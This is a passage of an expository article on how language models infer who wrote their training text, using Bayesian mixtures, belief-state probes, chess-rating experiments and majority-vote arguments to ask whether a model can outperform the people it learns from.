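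For Solomonoff's predictor, K(μ) × ln 2 replaces ln(1/w). Its predictions converge to the true source's probabilities, including the source's probabilities of making mistakes. M's list contains programs that answer questions far better than any human, but after a long text by a novice, those programs have almost no weight. Including better sources in the list is therefore not enough to make a predictor answer better than the person it is predicting.

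Neither M nor K(μ) can be computed. Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs ever produce x, and no general method can determine whether a program that has run for a long time without producing x will eventually do so. Chedid (2026) explains in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* that we can only approach M(x) from below, by running more programs for longer and adding the weights of those that have produced x. The search for the shortest program has the same problem, because a shorter candidate that has not yet finished might still turn out to work. In general, we therefore cannot calculate how good the bound is for a given source. Chedid also warns that Solomonoff's guarantees do not automatically transfer to Transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

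### From the ideal predictor to trained networks

A network can approximate the mixture without anyone programming Bayes's rule into it. Ortega and colleagues describe training in which a program repeatedly picks a source at random, generates a sequence from it and shows the network only the sequence. Predicting with the mixture over sources gives the lowest loss, so training pushes the network towards it. Researchers call this meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn about each new source. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network adapts by updating its memory of the current sequence.

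The simplest case is a coin with an unknown bias, where all biases are equally likely. The ideal predictor gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2). After three heads in four tosses, this is 4/6. The prediction depends only on the counts of heads and tails, and Ortega and colleagues found that the memory of a small trained network had a very similar structure.

The theory guarantees less about real training than about the ideal case. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for a trained network to behave like the mixture: some setting of its parameters must represent the mixture, and training must find that setting. The path puzzle in the previous section shows that training can fail to find such a setting even when one exists.

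*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to language models. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. For example, if a prompt lists several English words, each with its French translation, a model may translate the next one. Xie and colleagues argue that documents in the training data stay on one subject or in one format for long stretches, so predicting them well requires inferring the hidden concept that their parts share. They argue that the model infers the concept shared by the examples in a prompt in the same way.

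They tested this on a small artificial dataset with such hidden concepts, and two types of network learned from examples in the prompt. Some results fit poorly with a simple version of the theory. Larger models learned better from the prompt even when their training loss was the same, so the average loss does not determine how well a model makes such inferences. Performance also depended on the order of the examples, whereas in the quiz only the numbers of right and wrong answers matter.

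Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) generalize this connection in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. They show that when the statistics of the text do not depend on position, an ideal model's average loss never rises as it sees more context. How much the loss falls depends on the source. If every sequence comes from the same biased coin, earlier tosses give no useful information. If the source never produces two 1s in a row, only the previous token matters. If the number of 1s between two 0s must be even, a long run of 1s can leave the predictor unsure whether the count so far is odd or even. Riechers and colleagues calculated the lowest possible loss at each position for several such sources and found that Transformers approached these values during training. Their result covers prompts that resemble the training data, and they leave other prompts to future work.

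*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy problems to large language models, treating hidden concepts as the sources. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports an error bound of log(N)/τ for a mixture of N components after τ tokens of context. This has the same form as the bound for N equally likely authors divided by the length of the text.

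The most precise comparison is in Feder and Urbanke's *Learning Source Structure* (2026). They used artificial sources for which they could calculate the ideal mixture, and measured in bits how far trained Transformers were from it. In one experiment, they trained one model on coins that came up heads either 20% or 80% of the time and another on coins of every possible bias. On 256 tosses of a coin from the first group, the first model's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The corresponding ideal predictors differed by 2.290 bits.

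In a harder source, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values that changed independently, but the assignment of pairs to symbols was different in every sequence, so the model had to work it out each time. After 1,024 tokens, models with two layers had an extra loss of 0.13 to 0.14 bits per token, close to the 0.12 of a predictor that ignores the pairs. Models with eight layers and more training reached 0.040, compared with 0.038 for the ideal mixture.

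Feder and Urbanke then tested trained models on sources unlike those in training. They scrambled the symbols of another paired source, whose assignment had been the same throughout training. The ideal mixture for the training data could no longer fit the sequence, however long it was. After 1,024 tokens, the mixture's extra loss was 2.299 bits per token, and the Transformer's was 2.309. The theory thus predicts failures as well as successes, which makes the agreement more convincing. But these models had at most 26 million parameters and 64 symbols, so the experiments show that Transformers can approximate the mixture, but not that large language models do so for human authors.

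### Must a model infer the distribution of people?

The formula gives limited support for the conclusion that a good language model must have worked out what kinds of people wrote its training data and how common each kind is. The argument assumes that the model's loss is close to the minimum, that stable sources generated the data, and that the model has enough capacity to represent the ideal predictor. Even if all three assumptions hold, the conclusion is weaker than it appears.

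A low loss forces a model's predictions towards the mixture, because any loss above the minimum is divergence from it. But rare tokens contribute little to the average loss. If quiz answers make up one token in 10,000, ignoring the author's ability adds about 0.00002 bits per token to the loss, so a model could ignore it and still be very close to the minimum.

Stability means that a source keeps its characteristics throughout a text, and that new texts come from the same population of sources. Real documents often violate this. An article may quote several people, a student may paste in an expert's paragraph, and an author may get tired. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with the ideal mixture to break down when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources. They also trained the Transformer on sources that never changed, then changed the source partway through a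 test sequence. Like the mixture, the Transformer adapted slowly. When both halves of a paired source changed, its extra loss after 768 tokens was still 0.35 bits per token.

The two-layer and eight-layer models in the experiment with hidden pairs differed in capacity. A model that is too small, or that has not trained for long enough, may learn a predictor that uses only part of the structure.

If all three premises hold, the model must track whatever about the source changes the probabilities of future tokens. Statisticians call a summary of the data sufficient when nothing else in the data would improve the inference. In the quiz, the numbers of right and wrong answers form a sufficient summary. So does a single running score that adds 1.6 points for each right answer and subtracts 2.8 for each wrong one, since these are the base-2 logarithms of three and seven. Neither summary includes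 names, a list of authors or the order of the answers.

If a model loses a relevant distinction between contexts, its predictions get worse, and no later step can recover the distinction. Chedid gives an example with two equally common contexts. In the first, the next token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and in the second the probabilities are reversed. If a model represents both contexts in the same way, its best prediction is 0.5 for each token, which raises its average loss by 0.53 bits.

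Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, turned this reasoning into a general theorem. They group together all histories that give the same probabilities for everything that could follow, and call each group a causal state. Knowing the causal state is as useful for prediction as knowing the entire history. Any summary that predicts equally well must distinguish between all the causal states, because merging two of them mixes different probabilities for what follows and increases the uncertainty. Despite the name, a causal state need not correspond to any person or mechanism that produced the text, and Shalizi and Crutchfield say that causality enters their theory only in an extremely weak sense.

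The definition refers to the whole future because a difference between two texts may affect later tokens without affecting the next one. Suppose that one letter begins "It's Ann here" and another "It's Bob here". The next few words may have the same probabilities in both, but the signatures will differ. Riechers and colleagues point out that a predictor that remembered only its next-token probabilities would therefore do worse on later tokens. This point applies most directly to networks that carry a running summary from token to token. A Transformer can look back at the opening when it reaches the signature, so it doesn't need to have the name ready at every point in between.

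Even perfect predictions would not reveal which people wrote the data. If each quiz sheet has only two answers, the same population of 20% experts and 80% novices gets both right on 23.4% of the sheets, exactly one right on 37.2%, and neither right on 39.4%. A second population, in which half the people get 66% of questions right and the other half 18%, produces sheets in the same proportions. The same model is therefore ideal for both populations, although the best people score 90% in one and 66% in the other, so ideal predictions for such texts do not determine how good the best demonstrator is.

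Longer sheets would separate these two populations. After two right answers, the third is right with probability 0.72 in the first population and 0.63 in the second. But some differences would not show up in sheets of any length. Suppose that everyone has the same ability and fills in one sheet a day. On one day in five a person is alert and gets 90% right, and on the other days they are tired and get 30% right. Every possible sheet then has the same probability as in the population of experts and novices. The model has to distinguish two ways of answering, but nothing in the sheets shows whether these belong to two kinds of people or to the same person in two states.

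Learning to distinguish two sources barely reduces a model's loss if the sources make similar predictions. In another of Chedid's examples, one hypothesis gives the next token a probability of 0.70 and the other gives it 0.69. If the first hypothesis has a posterior probability of 95%, the mixture predicts 0.6995. A model that wrongly gave the two hypotheses equal probability would predict 0.695, and its loss would be almost the same.

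Matching predictions also do not show that a network calculates a posterior. Feder and Urbanke say that agreement in loss is not enough to establish this, and only experiments on the network's internal representations can settle the question.

### Better prediction without better performance

The mixture can predict a collection of texts better than any single author's habits can. In the quiz, suppose we predict the first answer on a sheet by an unknown author. The experts' habits give a right answer a probability of 0.9, but only 42% of first answers are right, so the average loss is 1.99 bits. Most of this loss comes from novices' wrong answers, which the experts' habits give a probability of only 0.1. The novices' habits give a right answer a probability of 0.3, for an average loss of 1.03 bits. The mixture gives a right answer a probability of 0.42, for an average loss of 0.98 bits, the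 lowest possible.

| Predictor of the first answer | Average loss in bits | Accuracy when it answers by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' habits | 1.99 | 90% |
| Novices' habits | 1.03 | 30% |
| Mixture | 0.98 | 42% |

The experts' habits thus have the highest loss and the highest accuracy. The mixture has a lower loss because it allows for the novices, which makes it answer wrongly more often than an expert would. Real experts would predict better than their habits suggest if asked to guess what other people had written, as the human participants in the prediction games were, because they would then form a mixture of their own.

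As the context grows, the mixture's predictions get closer to the true author's. But the mixture is a weighted average of its sources, so its accuracy at temperature 1 cannot exceed that of the best source. When the context is a sheet of correct answers, the mixture's accuracy approaches the experts' 90%.

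## Do trained models infer who is writing?

Researchers cannot tell from a network's loss whether it calculates a posterior over sources, so they also study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The clearest evidence comes from artificial sources, because researchers can calculate the correct posterior and compare it with the network's activations.

### Artificial sources with a known posterior

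Many of these experiments use hidden Markov models, which are always in one of several hidden states. At each step, a hidden Markov model produces a token and may move to another state, with fixed probabilities. An observer who sees only the tokens can calculate the probability of each hidden state. Researchers call these probabilities the belief state.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small Transformer on a source with three hidden states. A belief state assigns a probability to each hidden state. These probabilities add up to one, so each belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the correct belief states for all possible inputs form a fractal. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a constant and adds up the results, to predict the belief state from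 64 activations. The probe's predictions closely reproduced the fractal.

A probe with enough constants can fit almost anything, so the researchers also fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, where it still worked. When they paired the inputs with the wrong belief states, the fractal disappeared and every prediction fell at the centre of the triangle.

In this source, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so the probe might have recovered only the network's next prediction. A second source rules this out. It repeatedly produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows they have just seen the first bit of a group should consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next, whatever that first bit was, but must remember it to predict the third.

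The researchers measured the distances between the network's representations of different belief states. These closely matched the distances between the true belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no fit. They matched the distances between next-token probabilities much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. The network had therefore kept information needed only to predict later tokens, as expected from the theory of causal states. This information was spread across the network's layers, with no single layer containing all of it.

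Shai and colleagues did not directly test whether the network reached these belief states by Bayesian updating. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied this step in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* and concluded that attention, which a Transformer uses to combine information from earlier tokens, performs a partial version of the Bayesian update in parallel. They modified the equations for ideal prediction to allow for this limitation, and could then predict in detail the network's attention patterns and the shapes in its activations.

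Small networks can come very close to the correct probabilities. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained a Transformer with 2.7 million parameters on sequences that gradually reveal a secret one-to-one matching of 20 symbols. After five pairs, the next symbol has 15 possible partners, each with probability 1/15. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings and the training data contained only 100,000, so memorizing them would not help. The Transformer's predictions diverged from the correct probabilities by about 0.001 bits. On hidden Markov sources, the divergence was about 0.0002 bits.

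The type of network matters. In another task, the network saw 16 pairs of symbols and then had to recall the partner of a given symbol. The Transformer was always right and Mamba was right 97.8% of the time, but an LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.5%, no better than chance.

A predictor may also have to infer what kind of source produced a sequence. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) used sequences of pairs drawn from matchings of the numbers from 0 to 15. Half of the sequences added a fixed number, starting again from 0 after 15, and the other half used arbitrary matchings. A first pair of 3→8 is equally likely in both cases, so the probability of an addition rule stays at 50%. A second pair of 10→15 also fits "add 5" and is 15 times as likely under an addition rule as under an arbitrary matching. It raises the probability of an addition rule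 to 94%, and a third pair that fits raises it to 99.5%.

A small Transformer learned this task, with an average error of 0.12 bits in its uncertainty about the next number. The researchers then replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence, and listed the symbols' order at the start. The error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network 112 times larger also failed. The network succeeded when the symbols' meanings stayed fixed. It also succeeded with changing meanings when the rule swapped symbols in pairs, so that 3→8 implies 8→3, because recognizing this rule takes no arithmetic.

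These failures suggest that a network can use a clue about its source only if it can compute that clue. By the same reasoning, a language model that cannot check a proof could not use the proof's validity as evidence of the author's ability.

All these networks had trained on the kind of source they later had to predict. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead tested six existing language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with up to nine billion parameters. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov sources, most of which the researchers had designed for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes on the activations after that point recovered the belief states with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending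 on the source and the model.

The researchers then changed the activations so that they encoded a different belief state over the last ten letters. The predictions shifted towards those implied by the new belief state, especially when the change was in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief state did not produce this shift.

The result is limited because Balcells and colleagues selected sources that the models could predict almost optimally, and because a probe might calculate the belief state from some other feature encoded in the activations. The models' outputs were also less accurate than the probes might suggest. For each type of source, the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model's median accuracy matched that of a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. For most sources, a simple readout from the activations gave better predictions than the model's own output,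 so the models had computed information about the source that they did not fully use.

### Player strength in chess

Records of human chess games include a rating for each player. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two models to predict the next character in 16 million game records from the website Lichess. The training text contained only the moves. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

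Karvonen fitted probes to classify players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 from the model's activations at turns 25 to 35. The best probe for the larger model was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on a network with random parameters was right 69.3% of the time, because even an untrained network preserves some information from its input. Training therefore made the players' strength much easier to read from the activations.

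A probe shows that information is present, but the model may never use it. To test this, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this "skill vector" to the activations should make the model predict moves as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The model then played thousands of games against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, rated about 1300. Its scores, counting draws as half a win, were:

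| Starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The fall in the last column is fairly weak evidence, since many kinds of damage to a network would make it play worse. However, the edited model still made legal moves over 98% of the time. The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is more convincing because arbitrary damage is unlikely to improve play. The rise shows that the unedited model could play better than it did, and that activations related to player strength affect its choice of moves.

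Karvonen suggests that the unchanged model played so badly after random moves because it predicted the moves of the sort of players who would reach such a position. In support of this, the probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as games by weak players. The ideal predictor in the quiz example likewise gives worse answers after seeing mistakes. But the edited model still scored well below its 69.6% on the standard board, so a low estimate of the players' strength may not be the only reason for the poor play.

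On the standard board, adding the vector helped little. The average rating in the training data was 1690, which Karvonen thinks was already above the model's own ability. If so, the edit could only make the model use skill it already had. The vector may also reflect differences other than skill, since strong and weak players tend to reach different positions. *The Shape of Beliefs (2026)* gives another reason for caution about such edits. In language models that infer the mean and spread of a set of numbers, the activations for different estimates lie on a curved surface, and adding a fixed vector can change more than the intended estimate.

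The chess models tracked both the board and the players. Probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy. Karvonen also edited the activations to remove a piece the model was about to move, without changing the text of the game. The share of moves that were legal on the altered board rose from about 41% to 92%. Zhang and colleagues report that the activations of the chess models that play better than the players in their training data also reflect who is playing.

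### Writers of ordinary text

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that a language model can infer the beliefs, goals and other properties of a text's likely author, and that these inferences affect the text it produces. The claim is about how the model predicts writers, so it does not require the model to have beliefs or goals of its own.

Karvonen describes an early example, a 2017 study in which researchers trained a network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Linear probes on the network's activations could classify reviews as positive or negative better than the best earlier methods. A reviewer's opinion of a product affects many of the words in a review, so tracking that opinion helps predict them.

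Robin Staab and colleagues reported in 2023 that chatbots could often infer a Reddit user's location, age or income from indirect clues in the user's comments. This shows that the clues are in the text and that models can use them when asked. It is weaker evidence about next-token prediction, because these chatbots had received further training and because a model that can name an author's city when asked may not use that information to predict the next word.

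Models might also infer how truthful a writer is. Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models group together sources that usually write true statements, forming a "truthful persona". This could explain why fine-tuning a model on true answers can make it more truthful on unrelated subjects. Other researchers have made models' answers more truthful by editing the models' activations, but these edits may act on a representation of which statements are true rather than of who wrote them.

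Nobody can calculate the correct posterior over authors for real text, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a known variable in otherwise ordinary-looking text. Google's Gemma-2-2B model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea's program pushed the model's activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the program kept the same direction with 95% probability and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the documents alone.

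An ideal observer who knows the switching rule and Gemma's probabilities can name the current direction 76.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. A linear probe on the new model's activations was right 57.7% of the time, and its R² for the ideal observer's posterior was 0.49. The probe was far from exact, but each token provided only about 0.1 bits of evidence about the direction.

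Another model, trained on documents in which the program could switch to any of the other seven directions, had an R² of 0.41 on the original documents. The two models did equally well before the first switch in a document, when knowing the ring gives no advantage. The first model had therefore mostly learned to recognize the current direction from the words, and knowing which direction could follow which added much less.

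### Departures from exact inference

Bayesian inference also constrains a model's predictions in ways that researchers can test without examining its activations. For example, after seven heads in ten tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 67%, on the next toss. If it generates the following tosses itself, its prediction for the hundredth toss should also average 67%, because made-up tosses add no information about the coin.

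In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) called this the martingale property and tested it in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with simple artificial data. The property sometimes held over short generated sequences, but in some settings the predictions drifted as the sequences grew longer. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way Bayesian inference requires. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

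The test assumes that the order of the data is irrelevant. A model trained on web pages might reasonably assign a high probability to a list following a trend, and it could then apply Bayes's rule correctly and still fail. The results therefore rule out only Bayesian inference that treats order as irrelevant. The failure can still have practical consequences. Falck and colleagues describe a company that uses a language model to fill in the results of patients who have not yet taken part in a drug trial. The order of the patients carries no information, so a drift in the predictions could lead the company to the wrong decision.

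More recent language models also fall well short of exact inference. When Dalal and colleagues gave their matching tasks to leading models, the models' predictions changed in broadly the right way as evidence accumulated, but their error was about 55 times that of a small Transformer trained for the task. This figure is rough because the researchers had to estimate the large models' probabilities from small samples or from the five most likely tokens.

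A model can also predict a source accurately without learning the laws that govern it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A model that had already learned Newtonian mechanics should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The formula that best described its predictions made no physical sense, and it changed depending on which part of the data the researchers used.

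The researchers developed a more general version of this test, in which they adapted a model to many small datasets where the answer depends only on the true state of the system, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. A model that has learned this state should give the same answer for any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. In Othello, the models instead tended to give similar answers for positions with the same legal next moves, even when the boards differed.

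This is compatible with the finding that a small Transformer kept belief states separate even when their next-token probabilities were the same. A probe can detect information anywhere in the activations, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a model relies on when it learns a new task. The orbit result also fits the theory of prediction. Johannes Kepler could predict planetary positions from the geometry of ellipses before Newton explained the orbits by gravity. Likewise, a model trained to predict positions does not need to represent forces if it can work out the positions another way.

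The evidence that trained models infer features of a source is strongest for features that affect the coming tokens and that the network can compute, such as the hidden state of a simple process, the position on a chessboard or the strength of a player. Small networks can come within a hundredth of a bit of exact inference on a single kind of artificial source, but general language models are much less accurate. No one has measured how close they come to the correct posterior over human writers. Even a rough inference about the source can greatly affect performance, as it probably did when Karvonen's chess model played worse in games that looked like weak players' games.

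## Cancelling errors and choosing the right expert

A model that correctly infers that an expert is writing will, at best, answer as well as that expert. A model may still be able to outscore each of the writers in its training data without knowing anything they didn't, either because their mistakes differ and cancel out or because each of them writes mostly about what they know.

### Why a plain average cannot win

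Zhang and colleagues give transcendence a formal definition. The test draws each question x from some distribution, and a reward r(x, y) gives the value of answering it with y. Expert i gives the answer y with probability fᵢ(y | x). The expert's score, R(fᵢ), is the average reward over the questions and the expert's possible answers. A model with answer probabilities f transcends the k experts behind its data if

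R(f) > max{R(f₁), …, R(fₖ)}.

A model can transcend its experts even if, on each question, at least one of them would have done better than the model, because its score is compared with a single expert's score on the whole test.

With this definition, Zhang and colleagues prove the negative theorem behind the earlier example of two quiz contestants. When all the experts face the same questions and contribute equally, the ideal model is their plain average:

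f(y | x) = (1/k) × (f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)).

To find a model's score on a question, we multiply the probability of each answer by its reward and add up the results. Averaging the experts' probabilities therefore averages their scores:

R(f) = (1/k) × (R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)) ≤ max{R(f₁), …, R(fₖ)}.

The last step holds because an average of several numbers cannot exceed the largest of them. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any set of probabilities, so more text or a larger network would not change the result. But a program can alter the model's probabilities before using them, and real experts do not write equal amounts about every subject.

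### Low temperature as a majority vote

Lowering the temperature makes likely answers even more likely. Suppose that in a chess position with five legal moves, each player chooses the best move 40% of the time and each of the other four 15% of the time. The ideal model has the same probabilities, so it plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely option, so it plays the best move every time.

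Now suppose that the players still find the best move 40% of the time, but all make the same blunder in the other 60%. Greedy decoding then plays the blunder every time. The temperature formula gives the values in between:

| Temperature | Best move played when errors are spread over four moves | Best move played when all errors are the same blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 1/2 | 64% | 31% |
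| 1/4 | 93% | 16% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |

The players are equally good in both cases, so their scores alone do not tell us whether a low temperature will help.

Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts, although an answer needs only more votes than any other to win. They prove that a model transcends its experts at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it does so with greedy decoding.

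The vote can work even when all the games come from one player. Suppose this player picks a move at random 90% of the time and otherwise plays the best move. With five legal moves, the player chooses the best move 28% of the time and each of the others 18% of the time. A model that learned these percentages would always play the best move under greedy decoding. Ten specialists who each play perfectly in a different tenth of all positions and randomly in the rest would produce the same percentages and therefore the same result.

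Experts with different weaknesses can also correct each other. Suppose two players each find the best move 40% of the time. The first otherwise always makes one particular mistake, and the second always makes a different one. Under greedy decoding, a model trained on either player alone would always make that player's mistake. A model trained equally on both would assign 40% probability to the best move and 30% to each mistake, so it would always play the best move.

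Abreu and colleagues tested this kind of voting in a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences by simulated experts about some 25,000 invented people, places and other things. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held a false version of every other fact, such as one with the wrong country. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of the queries correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as the individual experts.

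The vote worked even though most experts were wrong about any given fact. About 20 of the 100 experts gave the true answer, while the other 80 divided their votes among many false ones. This depended on the experts' false beliefs being independent of each other, a favourable assumption that the researchers built into their program.

### Weak chess players and a stronger model

Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on human games, with rating cutoffs of 1000, 1300 and 1500, so the models learned from real people's errors. Each model had 50 million parameters, and the games came from a collection of about a billion on Lichess. The training text gave each game's moves and result, but no ratings or rules. To measure the models' strength, the researchers had each of them play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

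The two models that surpassed their data reached ratings of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, though the paper also reports about 1450 for the model with the 1000 cutoff. The idea for the study came from Maia 1, an earlier chess program with a different design, which learned from players rated between 1100 and 1200 but plays at around 1500.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers analysed 100 games that the model with the 1000 cutoff played at low temperature against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. They compared its move in each position with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1. The low-temperature moves matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, versus 22.6% for the temperature 1 moves, and raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points. In some positions the gain was over five points, which suggests that much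 of the benefit came from avoiding blunders at critical moments.

Avoiding occasional blunders can make a large difference over a whole game. The model made about 38 moves per game, and a player who blunders on 5% of moves would get through that many without a blunder in only 14% of games. A low temperature removes a blunder whenever a better move is more popular, so the model can play a whole game using moves that weak players often choose, but without their usual mistakes.

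This is a limited way of surpassing the players. Zhang and colleagues call the effect "just denoising of errors" and say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

The vote also falls well short of perfect play, since over 70% of the low-temperature moves differed from Stockfish's first choice. Some of these moves may have been nearly as good, but the most popular move among weak players is evidently often not the best one. Low-temperature sampling also only approximates a vote on moves, because the model writes each move one character at a time. Suppose 40% of players move the queen to one square, 30% make one knight move, and 30% make another. Since 60% of the moves begin with N, for knight, greedy decoding writes N first and ends up with a less popular move than the queen move.

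The model with the 1500 cutoff may have failed to surpass its data because its players' errors had more in common, so a vote removed fewer of them. The researchers suggest that players rated 1000 resemble 1500-rated players who make extra random errors, but that players rated 1500 do not resemble 2000-rated players in the same way. To test this, the researchers took common positions from a million games in each dataset and measured how evenly the players' choices were spread over the legal moves. The choices were most varied in the dataset with the 1000 cutoff and least varied in the one with the 1500 cutoff.

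This supports the explanation only weakly. The measure counts disagreement between good moves as well as mistakes, and it leaves out most positions from the middle of the game because they rarely recur. A network of this size may also be unable to play much above a rating of 1500, whatever data it is trained on. Karvonen suspected a similar limit in a chess model with the same number of parameters.

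Zhang and colleagues also found that several language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages more accurately at lower temperatures. They did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so the result doesn't show transcendence.

### How often people make the same mistake

The Marquis de Condorcet studied the mathematics of jury voting in 1785. His theorem assumes a choice between two options and voters who are each right with the same probability, greater than one half, independently of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the majority's probability of being right then rises as the group grows, approaching 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of 3, 75% in a group of 11, and about 98% in a group of 101.

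Jurors' votes may not be independent even if the jurors never speak to each other, because they may all believe the same lying witness. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) argued that jurors' votes usually depend on shared evidence, so Condorcet's assumption of independence fails. Adding jurors then helps only up to a point, because more jurors cannot correct evidence that misleads them all.

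We can restore independence by considering each body of evidence separately. Once we know what the witness said, one juror's mistake no longer makes another's more likely. But Condorcet's other assumption then fails, because most jurors may be wrong in the cases where the witness is lying. Dietrich (2008) concluded in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that no interpretation of the probabilities justifies both assumptions at once.

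A later theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows for misleading cases. It requires only that, in a precise sense, voters are more often competent than incompetent across different circumstances. A larger group is still more reliable, but its accuracy approaches a limit below 100%. This limit is the probability that the circumstances favour the right answer, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer.

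The same reasoning applies to an ideal language model under greedy decoding. The model learns how often people give each answer and gives the most common one, so its accuracy is the share of questions on which that answer is right, leaving ties aside. Suppose people average 70% on a set of yes-or-no questions. If 70% of people get each question right, the model gets them all right. But if 90% of people are right on three quarters of the questions and only 10% are right on the rest, the average is still 70% (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7), but the model scores only 75%, which is worse than a person who scores 80%.

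A vote can often remove slips such as typing errors and missed threats on a chessboard, because different people tend to make them at different times. Misconceptions are harder to remove. In the earlier example, three in ten texts named Sydney as the capital of Australia, and greedy decoding never repeated the mistake. If six in ten had named Sydney, greedy decoding would always have repeated it.

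Writers also copy from each other, which jurors voting in secret cannot do. In one classical model of dependent voting, each voter copies an opinion leader's judgment with some probability. On the internet, the opinion leader could be a mistaken article. Suppose 40% of the texts on some question copy an error from the same article, 30% are right, and the other 30% contain various errors, none of them common. Half of the texts that did not copy the article are right, but the copied error still wins the overall vote by 40% to 30%.

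*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) provides some evidence about how chess players' errors cluster. The study used positions with so few pieces that a computer could determine all the best moves. The difficulty of a position, measured by the proportion of available moves that were blunders, predicted errors better than the player's skill or the time available. In some positions, weaker players even made fewer errors than stronger ones.

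Players therefore tend to make mistakes in the same positions. A vote can still pick the best move if they make different mistakes. In the five-move example with scattered errors, every player chooses a wrong move 60% of the time in the same position, yet the best move still gets the most votes. The vote fails only if a particular wrong move is more popular than the best one, and we can't tell whether this is so from the difficulty of the position.

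### Experts who write about what they know

Abreu and colleagues accept that non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors do not always cancel out. They therefore consider a second route, skill selection, which relies on people writing more about the subjects they know. A lawyer, for example, is more likely than a cryptographer to comment on a question of law. The text about law then comes mostly from lawyers, and an ideal model of that text answers legal questions mostly as lawyers do.

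Suppose that two experts write equal amounts of text. Each answers 90% of questions correctly on their own topic and 30% on the other's, and each devotes 90% of their writing to their own topic. On a test divided equally between the topics, each expert scores (90% + 30%) ÷ 2 = 60%. On either topic, nine tenths of the text comes from the specialist and one tenth from the other expert, so the ideal model's accuracy is

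0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%.

The model beats both experts by 24 percentage points at temperature 1, without any voting. It can do this because the experts no longer contribute equally to each topic, which the negative theorem assumed they would. If they did, the model would score 60%.

This calculation weights each possible author by their posterior probability given the question. In the earlier quiz, the experts were better than the novices on every question, so identifying the author could at best bring the model up to the experts' level. Here a different person is better on each topic, so the model can outscore both people on a test that covers both topics, but it cannot exceed the specialist's 90% on either one.

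Abreu and colleagues derive a condition for two experts, a and b. Let rₐ and r_b be their expected scores on a question, let gₐ and g_b be the probabilities that each of them is the author, and let E stand for the average over the test questions. To beat expert a, the model must gain more than it loses on the occasions when it follows b instead:

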